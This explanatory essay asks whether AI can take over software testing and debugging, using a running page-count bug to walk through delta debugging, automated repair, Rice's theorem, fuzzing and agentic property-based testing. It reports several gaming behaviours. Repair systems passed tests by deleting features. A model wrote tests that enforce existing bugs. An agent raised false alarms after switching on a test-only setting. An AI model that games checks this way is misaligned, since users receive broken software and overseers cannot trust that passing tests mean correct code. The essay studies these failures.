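# Could advanced AI take over software testing and debugging, and how close is it?

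## What testing and debugging involve, and what is claimed for machines

Software testing means running a program to find out whether it behaves as it should. Debugging means tracing misbehaviour to the fault, or bug, in the code that causes it and removing that fault. Identifying a bug requires some idea of correct behaviour. Engineers call a statement of that idea a specification, which may be a paragraph of prose, a set of tests or a formula in formal logic. For much everyday software, the specification exists only as users' expectations.

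*Debugging and delta debugging*, a University of Washington lecture for software engineering students, distinguishes between a defect (a person's mistake in the code), an error (a wrong computation) and a failure (a visible breach of the specification). Debugging starts at the failure and works back to the defect. A defect can remain in a program for years without causing a failure because nobody has run the program on an input that triggers it.

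### One bug, from the first test to the repair

Suppose a shop's website spreads its list of products over several pages, and a programmer writes this function to count them:

`pages(n, size) = n // size + 1`

Here n is the number of items, size is how many fit on a page, and // is division rounded down. The programmer tries 25 items at 10 to a page. The function computes 25 // 10, which is 2, and adds 1 to get 3. That is right, because 25 items fill two pages and leave five for a third. The programmer keeps this as a test, which passes. The test is a few lines of code that call the function, compare the answer with the expected 3 and report a pass or a failure.

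Some weeks later the shop has 30 products, and a customer finds that page four is empty. The function calculated 30 // 10 + 1, which is 4. With ten items to a page, it goes wrong only when the number of items is a multiple of ten, so a tester who picks numbers at random has a one in ten chance of hitting the fault on each try. Even then, the tester needs some way of knowing that 4 is wrong, which testers call a test oracle.

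An engineer investigating the complaint first reproduces the failure by calling the function with 30 and 10 and getting 4. The engineer then looks for the root cause, the fault that produces the visible failure. Here, the "+ 1" counts a partly filled last page even when the items fill their pages exactly and there is no such page. Hiding links to empty pages could stop the complaint, but the function would still return the wrong number to every other part of the site that uses it.

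Next the engineer writes a patch, a change to the code meant to remove the bug. The obvious patch is to delete the "+ 1". Thirty items then give 3 pages, but 25 items give 2, so the last five products no longer appear in the shop. This is a regression, something that worked before a change and fails after it. Engineers rerun their old tests after every change to catch regressions, and here the test with 25 items fails. A better patch is `(n + size - 1) // size`, which adds just enough to push any leftover items onto another page. With this patch, 25 items give 34 // 10, which is 3, 30 items give 39 // 10, also 3, and 31 items give 40 // 10, which is 4. The engineer adds the case of 30 items as a second test and runs both tests, which pass.

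Passing both tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because a function that always returned 3 would pass them too. That would be an extreme case of what researchers call an overfitted patch, one that passes the tests but is still wrong. A better check here is the general rule that the pages must have room for every item and no page may be empty. If p is the answer, then (p − 1) × size < n ≤ p × size. A rule that must hold whenever the program runs is called an invariant, and programmers often don't write theirs down. The original function breaks this one whenever n is a multiple of the page size.

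Neither test covers an empty list, for which the old function returns 1 and the repaired one returns 0. Under the rule, 0 is correct. But a designer who wants visitors to an empty shop to see a single page with the words "Nothing here yet" would want 1 and would call the repair a regression, and a reader can't tell from the code which result is intended.

### Language models, agents and AGI

The machines are mostly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text, much of it computer code, to predict how a text continues. This lets them write prose and code on request. A language model on its own only returns text, so if given the page-count function and the complaint, it could propose a new formula, but somebody would have to try it out. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. An agent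 could call the function with 30 items, see that it returns 4, edit the file and rerun the tests.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research and found no accepted definition of an agent. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works "with little to no human oversight". A debugging tool that stops for an engineer's approval before every command is an agent by Anthropic's definition but hardly one by the Singapore definition, so for any reported success it helps to know how often a person stepped in.

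Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an even looser term. Broadly, it means a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and staff checked, lists eight definitions. Its own, which is close to the one in OpenAI's charter, is a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Others on the list set the bar at the typical member of a profession, or at the best human experts in virtually every cognitive task. In debugging, the first of these would require a system to match an average engineer, and the second would require it to match the few engineers who can fix bugs that everyone else has given up on.

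*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) measures AI models against the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and scores models on each using adapted psychological tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Most well-educated adults cannot debug a web browser, so a system could score 100% without being able to do an engineer's job. A system with poor memory and uneven abilities might also do much of that job long before anyone called it AGI. Sarma and colleagues allow for this when they warn that AI abilities may stay uneven, exceptional in some fields and weak in others. The time until AGI and the time until machines take over debugging are related, but may be quite different.

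### Three claims of different strength

People who say that AI will take over testing and debugging may mean any of three things.

The modest claim is that machines help engineers. Early in 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude to search for security flaws in Firefox, Mozilla's browser. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that Mozilla received more than a hundred bug reports and pulled in several engineering teams to check them and write the patches. This made the browser safer but gave the engineers a great deal of extra work, which Mozilla likened to an incident response. Judging whether a tool helps therefore requires comparing what engineers get done with and without it, counting the time they spend checking its output.

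A much stronger claim is that machines can replace engineers at equal quality. In April 2026, the Firefox team reported in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that an early version of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found 271 vulnerabilities, all of which the team fixed in a single release. (A zero-day is a security flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called the number extraordinary. Mozilla judged the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. This is a clear claim of equal quality, and it comes from people with long experience of such researchers' work, but it covers only finding bugs, and only security bugs. The bug on the shop's fourth page is no use to an attacker, so a search for security flaws would have no reason to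 report it.

The strongest claim, that machines will deliver software without bugs, dates back at least to the 1950s. IBM (1954) predicted that FORTRAN, its system for translating mathematical formulas into machine instructions, "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". It estimated that those two activities made up about half the cost of solving a problem by computer, and expected to save that half. Backus and colleagues (1957), in *Fortran Automatic Coding System*, recalled the hope that the computer would "produce as good programs as human coders (but without the errors)", which combines the claims of equal quality and bug-free software. FORTRAN did take over the translation and eliminated a whole class of slips, but a mistake in the programmer's formula would still end up in the machine code. For example, under the 1954 rules, dividing whole numbers dropped the remainder. If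 a programmer had written the page count as n/m+1, the program would have given 4 pages for 30 items at 10 per page, instead of 3.

Mozilla's statement ends with a modern version of the same promise, that defects are finite and "we can finally find them all". Mozilla argues that Firefox's complexity is limited because its modular design lets people reason about it, and that the model has found no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. The second point supports the claim less than it seems to, because the comparison cannot reveal bugs that neither people nor models can find. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that code written with AI may outgrow human understanding, in which case the number of bugs could grow as fast as the ability to find them.

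Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. An engineer who works twice as fast with a model's help is still doing the work. A model as good as the best human tester would still miss some bugs, as human engineers always have. Finding bugs, however many, does not show that none are left. Software could also become bug-free without replacing engineers, who could write the specification while a machine proves that the code meets it. A benchmark score, a company trial or a tally of vulnerabilities should therefore be weighed against the particular claim it bears on, which is quite often the modest one.

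### Automation before language models

Engineers have automated parts of debugging for decades. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, presented a method called delta debugging, which applies different subsets of the changes to the old version of a program and tests each result until only the change that caused the failure remains. He used it on GDB, a widely used debugging program, after a new release with 178,000 changed lines stopped working with his graphical front end. His first run took 470 tests and 48 hours. A second, which kept related changes together, took 289 tests and 20 hours. Both found the same line, where the start of a message had changed from "Arguments to give program" to "Argument list to give program", which the front end could not parse.

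Delta debugging needs a version that once worked and an automatic test that can tell working versions from broken ones. The page-count function never worked at 30 items, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. Delta debugging also identifies only the change that triggered the failure, not what to do about it. Zeller noted that the new GDB message was grammatically correct, so one could as well blame the front end for depending on the exact wording. He reversed the change in his own copy, and a later upgrade let the front end handle the new wording.

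Automated repair came ten years later, in 2009, when Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues published *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*. Their system used tests in place of a specification. One test failed because of the bug, and a handful of others passed and had to keep passing after the repair. The system randomly deleted, inserted or swapped statements, mostly in the parts of the program that ran during the failing test. It kept the variants that passed the most tests, combined and edited them again, and stopped when one passed them all. The team tried it on ten C programs totalling about 63,000 lines, and it found a patch for every one. A little under 60% of runs succeeded, and those took about three minutes on average. *GenProg*, a 2012 journal paper by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the method under the name researchers now use.

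GenProg had no information about what a program was for beyond the tests it received. Weimer and colleagues reported patches that removed features as a result. One program that tidied the layout of source code went into an endless loop on certain comments, and the patch fixed the loop by removing the handling of ordinary C comments. In a Tetris game, the patch closed a security hole by ignoring every player's saved preferences. When the team left out the test for submitting data to a small web server, the patch disabled that feature. GenProg also needed a bug it could reproduce, and it could only reuse statements already in the program. The page-count function consists of one statement, so GenProg could have repaired it only if a correct page count existed elsewhere in the shop's code.

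Language models lifted that last restriction, since they can write a line that the program has never contained. By January 2023 researchers were reporting that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was good at fixing bugs. The chatbot could not run the program, however, so a person had to paste in the patch and find out whether it worked. Over the next few years, agents became able to do this themselves. Mozilla said in April 2026 that computers had been "completely incapable" of finding flaws by reasoning through source code until a few months earlier, and that they now excelled at it. Once an agent of that generation has a reason to think that 4 is wrong, it can take the page-count function through the whole cycle, from the call with 30 items to the rerun of the tests. The shop still has to tell it whether an empty shop should have one page or none.

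## Whether anything prevents a machine from doing this work in principle

Debugging consists largely of guesses that a computer can test. Every run during the repair of the page-count function returned a number or a pass/fail result, which a program can read as easily as a person can. Testing a wrong guess takes a fraction of a second of computing, and restoring the old file undoes the change. A machine that guesses worse than an engineer can therefore still find the repair if it guesses often enough and has a reliable sign of when to stop.

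In *Verifiability*, Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, builds a general forecast on this idea. He argues that conventional programs automated the tasks people could specify step by step, and that neural networks will automate the tasks whose results a machine can verify. Such a task must allow each attempt to start afresh, be efficient enough to attempt many times, and have an automatic process that can reward each attempt. A network can then practise the task during training as well as retry it on the job. Karpathy counts code among the tasks where progress is fast and may surpass the best experts, and expects work that depends on context and common sense to lag.

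Some debugging tasks meet these conditions better than others. The page-count function meets all of them, since it runs in an instant and the rule about full and empty pages can check every answer. But a payment system might fail once a month, when thousands of customers happen to pay at the same moment. Nobody can reset that situation at will, and a single attempt may take weeks. The argument is strong for bugs that an engineer can reproduce and a program can recognise, and much weaker for others.

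### What the word AGI already contains

Some definitions of AGI all but include the ability to debug software. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reserves the term in its briefing *AGI* for systems that can take over "the vast majority of non-physical work" and do it as well as experts, even on projects that last for months. Debugging is non-physical work, and METR lists software development among the fields that such a system could automate. Debugging might still fall outside the "vast majority", but there is no obvious reason it would.

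The conclusion does not follow under other definitions. METR also mentions one that sets the bar at $100 billion in profits, which a company might earn even if its system never fixed bugs. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its standard, expressly excludes specialised know-how of economic value, and warns that its scores do not directly predict automation.

The more informative questions are whether a system well short of AGI could do the job and how reliable its work would be. Karpathy's argument gives some reason to think such a system could do it, because a network can practise debugging without becoming good at everything else. Reliability is harder, because small error rates compound. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) pointed out that if each of N parts of a program is correct with probability p, the whole is correct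 with a probability of roughly p^N. With a thousand parts, each 99.9% likely to be right, the program has about a 37% chance of being bug-free. With ten thousand such parts, the chance is about one in 22,000.

### Rice's theorem

Some people suspect that mathematics forbids a machine from judging programs at all, because of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem covers properties of what a program does when it runs, such as counting pages correctly, but not properties of its text, such as containing a plus sign, which any text editor can check. If some programs have a given property of the first kind and others lack it, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it has that property.

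The proof rests on an older result, the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could use it to write a new program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text. The new program would then loop forever if the answer was yes and stop if it was no. Given its own text, the new program would loop if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and stop if the procedure predicted that it would loop. The procedure would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

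Now suppose that somebody offers a perfect checker for page-count functions, one that reads any function and always answers correctly whether it counts pages properly. Take any program A and any input x, and write a new function t(n, size) with two steps:

1. Run A on x and ignore the result.
2. Return `(n + size - 1) // size`.

If A stops on x, then t goes on to return the right number of pages every time. If A runs forever, t never returns anything, so it is not a correct page-count function. The checker's verdict on t would therefore reveal whether A stops on x. That would solve the halting problem, so the perfect checker cannot exist either. The same construction works for other properties once a program that has the property replaces the page formula in step 2. (If a program that never answers already has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.)

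This rules out a single procedure that answers correctly for every program. It does not rule out a procedure that sometimes answers "don't know", or a proof about a particular program. For example, a programmer could count the pages needed for n items by starting p at 0 and, as long as n is above 0, subtracting size from n and adding 1 to p. When size is at least 1, this loop must stop, because n is a whole number that falls on every pass and the loop ends once n reaches 0 or less. This argument covers infinitely many inputs. It fails when size is 0, and the loop can then run forever. With 30 items, for instance, n stays at 30.

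In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell if a program halts, using 2,328 programs from the 2025 edition of an international competition for verification tools. For each program, a model had to answer that the program stops on all inputs, that it can run forever, or "unknown". Under the competition's scoring, a correct "stops" earns 2 points and "unknown" earns 0, while wrongly answering that a program can run forever loses 16 points and wrongly answering that it stops loses 32. The researchers therefore drew ten answers per program from each model and recorded "unknown" whenever the answers conflicted.

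On this scheme OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have placed them second and third, behind a specialised tool. GPT-5 ended up with "unknown" on about 3% of programs and Claude on about 8%. The comparison ignores cost, and the models had different computing resources from the tools. Still, two general-purpose models from 2025 could usually solve the problem on a large and varied collection of programs, even though no procedure can solve it in general.

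The models were much worse at giving evidence for their answers. When a model answered that a program can run forever, it also had to describe the endless run in a form that a separate program could check. Only about 41% of GPT-5's correct answers of this kind came with a description that passed, and Claude's share was nearly the same. Most of the failed descriptions were properly formatted, but the checker rejected the run they described. Such a report is awkward for an engineer to act on, because the justification for its verdict is probably wrong even though the verdict itself is probably right. Performance also fell as programs grew longer.

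Nobody has shown that people are exempt from the theorem. Turing (1950) considered the objection that such results reveal a weakness in machines which the human mind does not share, and replied that its supporters had only asserted this, "without any sort of proof". He added that people give wrong answers too often to take much pride in a machine's failure. Even a short loop can be hard for people to analyze, as one named after the mathematician Lothar Collatz shows. Start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. For decades, mathematicians found that the loop stopped for every number they tried but could not prove that it always would. OpenDSA, a computer science textbook, predicts that somebody will settle the question one day, but that there will always be another piece of code that resists analysis.

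Rice's theorem is therefore no reason to keep human engineers in testing and debugging. It does not rule out bug-free software either, because a team can accept only programs that come with a proof of correctness instead of trying to judge every possible program.

### Testing every case

The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Real computers have limited memory, so in principle one could settle any question about a program by trying every case, but there can be too many cases to try. Suppose the page-count function takes two 64-bit numbers, a common size in modern languages. Each number has 2^64 possible values, so there are 2^128 pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, running them all would take about 10^22 years, which is hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe. A million such machines would still need 10^16 years.

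Dijkstra made the same calculation for a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying all 2^54 would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that tests can reveal bugs but can never prove that a program has none. At a billion multiplications a second, the job would now take about seven months, but adding one bit to each input multiplies the work by four.

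Dijkstra's remark is too strong if taken literally. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne points out that when a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them proves it correct, and that any test shows whether the function is correct for the input it uses. If the shop never lists more than a million products and offers page sizes from 1 to 100, there are only about 100 million cases, and testing them all would take a tenth of a second at the same rate. Most programs have far more possible inputs, and for them Dijkstra is right in practice.

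His solution was to reason about the program's structure instead of treating it as a black box. For the repaired page count, suppose dividing n by size gives a quotient q and a remainder r. If r is 0, adding size − 1 before dividing is not enough to reach another page, so the function returns q, which is right because the items fill exactly q pages. If r is at least 1, the addition brings the total to at least the next multiple of size, so the function returns q + 1, which is right because the leftover items need their own page. Checking these two cases replaces 2^128 tests, but the argument assumes that n + size − 1 is an ordinary sum. On a 64-bit machine, a very large n can make that sum too big to store, and the function may then return a wrong answer.

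After proving that a simple search loop was correct, Dijkstra admitted that "the pomp and length" of the proof infuriated him, and that a programmer who had to supply one for every loop could never write a program of any size. A machine may not share this limit on human patience. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring machine-checked proofs into ordinary software work, because a small, trustworthy program can reject every invalid proof and make the agent try again. The agent can then guess and check quickly, which is also what makes debugging a promising task for AI.

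### Two arguments from difficulty

Mathematics aside, experienced programmers have long argued that the work is harder than it looks to people who build tools for it. In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) divided its difficulties into accidental ones, which come from the tools of the day, and essential ones, which lie in working out a program's interlocking ideas. Slow machines and awkward languages are accidental difficulties, and better tools had already removed much of that burden. Eliminating all the accidental work would make programmers ten times as productive only if it had taken nine tenths of their effort, and Brooks believed that the conceptual part now took most of it. He did not expect artificial intelligence to change this, because the hard thing about software is "deciding what to say, not saying it".

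The page-count bug is essential in this sense because the programmer had the wrong idea about the last page rather than mistyping something. A tool that only sped up typing would not have prevented it.

However, Brooks's arithmetic applies to tools that leave the thinking to people, and a system that can explain why the "+ 1" is wrong does some of that thinking. He saw four sources of essential difficulty: software is complex, it must fit arbitrary outside systems, it keeps changing, and nobody can draw a good picture of it. At least the first and last are hard partly because people can hold or visualise only so much. A machine that could keep more of a program in view might handle them more easily. Brooks himself imagined an automated debugging assistant whose suggestions would become more specific as people told it more about a system's structure, though he thought it would mainly pass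 the experience of the best programmers on to beginners. His point about complexity still matters. He argued that it grows much faster than the size of a program, and the models that Sultan and colleagues tested did get worse on longer code.

The other argument comes from Brian Kernighan, co-author of *The Elements of Programming Style*. He remarked that everyone knows debugging is twice as hard as writing a program, and asked how anyone who writes code as cleverly as possible will ever debug it. If that holds for machines, a model that writes code at the limit of its ability will create bugs it cannot fix.

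Åkesson answers in *Kernighan's lever* that cleverness is not fixed. Programmers who struggle with a bug slightly beyond their ability become better programmers, and so learn to debug the code. This applies better to people than to language models. *A Definition of AGI* gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero out of ten points for storing new long-term memories, which suggests that neither model would have retained what it learned from debugging in one session for the next, apart from any notes it had saved.

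Even if debugging is twice as hard as writing code, as Kernighan quipped without any measurement, machines could still master it, though later than writing. The system that debugs the code can also be different from the one that wrote it. A stronger model can debug a weaker model's code, or the same model can be given far more time and attempts. Kernighan's quip does become a practical warning when the best available model writes code at the limit of its ability, because there is no stronger model to repair it. The sensible response is to write simpler code than one is capable of, a lesson many programmers already take from Kernighan.

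### Intent that nobody wrote down

None of these objections applies to the empty shop, for which the repaired function returns 0 pages. A variant could return 1 there, agree with the repaired function everywhere else and pass the same two tests. A machine could work out what each version does on every input and still not know which is correct, because that depends on what the shop's owner wants. This obstacle differs from Rice's theorem, which concerns questions that have answers, though no single procedure can always find them. Here the code doesn't contain the answer, so even an imaginary machine that could solve the halting problem couldn't work it out from the code.

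The engineer who wrote the rule that no page may be empty was thinking about shops with products, and may never have considered an empty one. The rule seems to favour 0, but proving that the function obeys it would not correct any such oversight. Brooks made this point in 1986, arguing that even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and that much of the work of building software is debugging the specification. Kleppmann expects this to become the main difficulty once machines write the proofs, since somebody must still know whether the proven properties are the ones that people cared about. He still regards this as progress, because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

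A machine can look for evidence outside the function. The website may already contain the message "Nothing here yet", or an old complaint may mention a blank screen, and either would be a good reason to choose 1. A human engineer would look in the same places and has no better access to the answer. Sometimes there is nothing to find because the owner has never thought about it. Brooks held that clients "do not know what they want" and usually do not know which questions they need to answer. He thought they could not specify a modern program exactly before trying some versions of it, so he recommended building prototypes early.

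That advice would suit an agent too. It could build both versions of the empty shop within minutes, show them to the owner and ask which to keep. If the owner picks the page with the message, the agent has to change the rule as well as the function, or its next round of checks will report the owner's choice as a bug.

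## How machines find bugs

To find a bug, a tester needs an input that triggers it and some way to recognise that the result is wrong. One machine can try millions of inputs overnight, but recognising a wrong result is often harder. If a programmer calls the original page-count function with a page size of 0, the division fails and the program stops with an error message, which any tool can detect. If the programmer calls it with 30 items at 10 to a page, it returns 4 instead of 3 without an error. Because 4 is a plausible number of pages, a tool can't tell from the run alone that the result is wrong.

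Researchers call this difficulty the test oracle problem. It is worst for logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes as violations of a program's own implicit rules, or invariants. These violations rarely cause crashes, so a tool that detects only crashes will miss most logic bugs however many inputs it tries.

### Where an oracle can come from

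*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey of research on tests written by language models, lists four things an oracle can do. An oracle can predict an exact result, such as 3 pages for 25 items, or check a property, such as every item having a place and no page being empty. It can also compare several runs of the program or rely on a person to judge the output.

An oracle can be too weak or too strict. For the shop, a test might check that adding ten items, at ten to a page, adds exactly one page. The faulty function always satisfies this rule. It gives 4 pages for 30 items and 5 for 40, and since both are one too many, the difference is right. An example of an oracle that is too strict is a test of a program that sorts customers by surname, if the test requires two customers called Smith to appear in a particular order. Unless somebody asked for that order, the test will reject programs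 that sort correctly.

Tools can detect memory errors unusually reliably. In languages such as C, a faulty program can read or write outside the memory set aside for its data, often without any visible effect. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program when this happens. Mozilla relied on it in the search that led to 271 fixes in Firefox. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) that "either you trigger Address Sanitizer or you don't", and that if the AI agent doesn't, it has to keep working. Mozilla saw fewer than 15 false alarms, most of which arose because the agent had changed the conditions, for instance by switching on a setting meant only for testing.

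Many serious bugs don't cause a crash. A program that shows one customer another customer's order runs normally while doing so, and spotting the fault requires some idea of what the program is for. The security company Palo Alto Networks built a system called NOVA that reads source code, and ran it on 3,915 open-source projects. It reported 14,090 vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). Only 8% belonged to the categories that crash-based tools handle well. Much of the rest concerned permissions, as when a program checks who a user is but not whether that user is allowed to do what they ask. These are the company's own figures, and outsiders cannot check them because it has not named the affected projects.

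### Tests that copy the bug

An easy way to get an oracle is to run the existing code and record what it does. A model asked to write tests for the original page-count function might call it with 30 and 10, get 4, and write a test that expects 4. That test passes now but will fail when someone fixes the function.

The Japanese technology publication @IT warns that companies replacing decades-old systems without a reliable specification can mistake old faults for correct behaviour, because their engineers test the new system by comparing its outputs with the old one's on the same inputs. Real transactions make good inputs because they reflect what actually happened, but they rarely include unusual cases such as 29 February. Disguising them for privacy can also hide bugs. In one project, engineers replaced every customer's name with "Test Taro", and an error that only long names triggered disappeared.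 The article recommends treating writing tests and searching for bugs as separate jobs. A model asked to write tests that reproduce a program's behaviour will confirm its faults, but it can find them if asked which inputs might overflow a field.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests require faulty behaviour in order to pass. They took 145 past changes to three widely used Python projects: SciPy for scientific computing, pandas for data analysis and Qiskit for quantum computing. They introduced small errors into the changed code, such as swapping one arithmetic operator for another, and kept only errors that the project's own tests missed but that some test could expose. They then gave the faulty code to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, without telling it about the fault, and asked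 it to write a test for the changed lines. The model had up to six turns to make the test pass.

The researchers ran each test on the faulty code and on the correct code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they enforced the bug. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and exposed it. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions. In one SciPy case, the bug reversed a check for a missing component, so an ordinary call failed, and the model wrote a test requiring the call to fail. At the end of the project history that the team studied, 83% to 91% of the bug-enforcing tests still enforced their bugs.

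These were artificial errors, and a stronger model might have detected more of them. But part of the problem is the procedure, which the researchers took from existing tools. Such tools keep a generated test only if it passes on the current code, so they would have discarded the few tests that exposed a bug. Models also tend to treat code as correct when judging tests written by others. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model was less accurate at recognising correct tests when the code was faulty. Asked to justify one rejection, the model gave the faulty code's output as the expected value.

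### Fuzzing

One widely used brute-force method is fuzzing, which CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) defines as feeding a program random or deliberately malformed data to detect bugs. An engineer first writes a small driver that passes data into the code. The fuzzer then generates an input, runs the program on it and watches for a crash or an alarm from a checker. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reached. They keep the inputs that reached new code, change them slightly and try again, so the search gets deeper into the program.

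Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, OSS-Fuzz, had helped to find and fix more than 10,000 flaws by August 2023. The main drawback of fuzzing, according to Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, is that each run takes many hours of preparation. The team is building a system in which a language model supervises the whole process, from analysing the code to classifying the results.

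A fuzzer that tried random values on the page-count function would soon try a page size of 0 and report the crash. It would also try thousands of exact multiples of the page size but report none of them, because the wrong answers don't cause a crash. To catch these, it needs something to compare the answers with, such as the slow loop from the previous section, which counts pages by repeated subtraction and correctly gives 3 for 30 items. The fuzzer could then report every input on which the two versions disagree.

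Engineers use the same method on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes generating random programs, running each one before and after part of the compiler had processed it, and checking that its behavior hadn't changed. The tester doesn't need to know what any of the programs should do. The method uncovered five bugs in one component of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, before new ones became rare. Such random testing tools, called fuzzers, can also get stuck, because once they hit a bug they keep finding new ways to trigger it. The usual remedy is to fix the bug and continue, but outsiders can't do that if the compiler's code is secret.

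### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution, which several researchers proposed around 1976, runs a program on symbols that stand for any number, whereas fuzzers try particular numbers. At each branch, where the program's next step depends on a condition, the tool notes the condition and follows both routes. It then passes the list of conditions for each path through the code to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy all of them at once.

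For the page-count function, the tool can write the number of items as n = q × size + r, where r is the remainder. The function returns q + 1. The property to check is that this many pages hold all the items and one page fewer would not. One page fewer is q pages, which hold q × size items, and that is too few only when r is above 0. The tool therefore uses the solver to check whether r can be 0, and the solver returns an example, such as 30 items at 10 to a page. The tool doesn't have to find a multiple of the page size by chance.

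This precision matters most for rare cases. A random date falls on 29 February about once in 1,461 tries, but a solver can work out directly that a branch requires that date. However, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2^30 paths, or more than a billion, and loops add more. Symbolic execution also needs source code in a form that the solver can represent mathematically, which is hard for old languages with many dialects. @IT suggests using a language model to translate the old code and the solver to find the inputs.

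Symbolic execution still doesn't solve the oracle problem. Without the property about full pages, the tool would follow the function's only path and find that it can crash when size is 0, but would report nothing about 30 items.

### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, the programmer's main contribution is that missing rule. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, contrasts this method with tests of single examples. A programmer who overlooks an unusual case when writing the code will probably overlook it when writing such tests too. With property-based testing, the programmer writes a rule and describes the permitted inputs, and a tool generates inputs until one breaks the rule.

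The rule for the page count is again that the pages hold all the items and one page fewer would not. With 25 items and ten per page, the original function returns 3, which passes because three pages hold 30 items and two hold only 20. With 30 items it returns 4, but three pages are enough, so the test fails. If the tool randomly picks item counts up to a million and page sizes from 1 to 100, the item count is an exact multiple of the page size in about one pair in twenty, so a hundred tries have a better than 99% chance of catching the bug. The tool will also flag an empty shop, where the function returns 1 and zero pages would do, although the owner may want that page.

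The hard part is choosing a property that is true of every correct output but strict enough to catch bugs. For sorting, Maaz and colleagues give the example of checking that no number in the result is larger than the next, but a broken function that always returned an empty list would pass. The survey of generated tests adds that the output must contain the same elements as the input, which rules this out. Some properties can be reused in many programs. For example, encoding data and then decoding it should return the original, and a tester can check this without knowing what the encoded form should look like.

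### Agents that guess the rule

A language model can read a function's name, its comments and the code that calls it, and propose the property the function should satisfy. Most agents then look for an input that violates that property. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents usually test only code they suspect, so the assumptions that lead them to judge other code safe go untested. A clean report may therefore mean that the code is sound or that the agent misunderstood it.

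One example comes from Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats. The program keeps two records of how many colour channels each pixel has, which must agree. A check appears to enforce this by comparing the types of colour, but one special type matches everything, so a crafted file can make the program record 13 channels in one place and 1 in the other. This causes no failure until much later, when code in another source file reads past the end of its data. An agent that reads the check can easily conclude that the two records always agree. A fuzzer gets no signal that the mismatch matters, and it is unlikely to meet all the conditions for the later failure by chance.

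CODE-AUGUR combines the two. Whenever the agent considers code safe, it writes its assumption into the program as an assertion, a line that raises an alarm if the assumption fails. A fuzzer then tries to set off the alarm. If it succeeds, the agent decides whether the program or the assumption is wrong, and corrects the assumption if necessary. In the page-count function, the agent would assert the rule about full pages just before the function returns its answer, and the fuzzer would find an input that breaks the rule almost at once.

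Luo and colleagues report that their system found between 34% and 370% more bugs than two leading rivals in tests on two benchmarks with two different language models. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, 16 of which developers had confirmed or fixed. Security flaws like these often end in a memory error, so an agent with a good oracle can eventually find out whether a suspected bug is real. This makes them an easier test than ordinary software bugs.

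### Property-based testing by an agent

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, ran such a test on 100 Python packages. They chose 30 well-known ones by hand and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 that people download most. Their agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and took six steps:

1. Work out whether the target is a file, a module or a single function.
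2. Read its code and documentation and see how other code uses it.
3. Propose properties that this evidence supports.
4. Write them as property-based tests.
5. Run the tests, and decide for each failure whether the code or the test is at fault.
6. Report the bug if convinced that it is real.

The agent also had to question tests that passed. In one run, it noticed that a test it had written suppressed every error. When it removed the code that did this, the test failed and exposed a bug.

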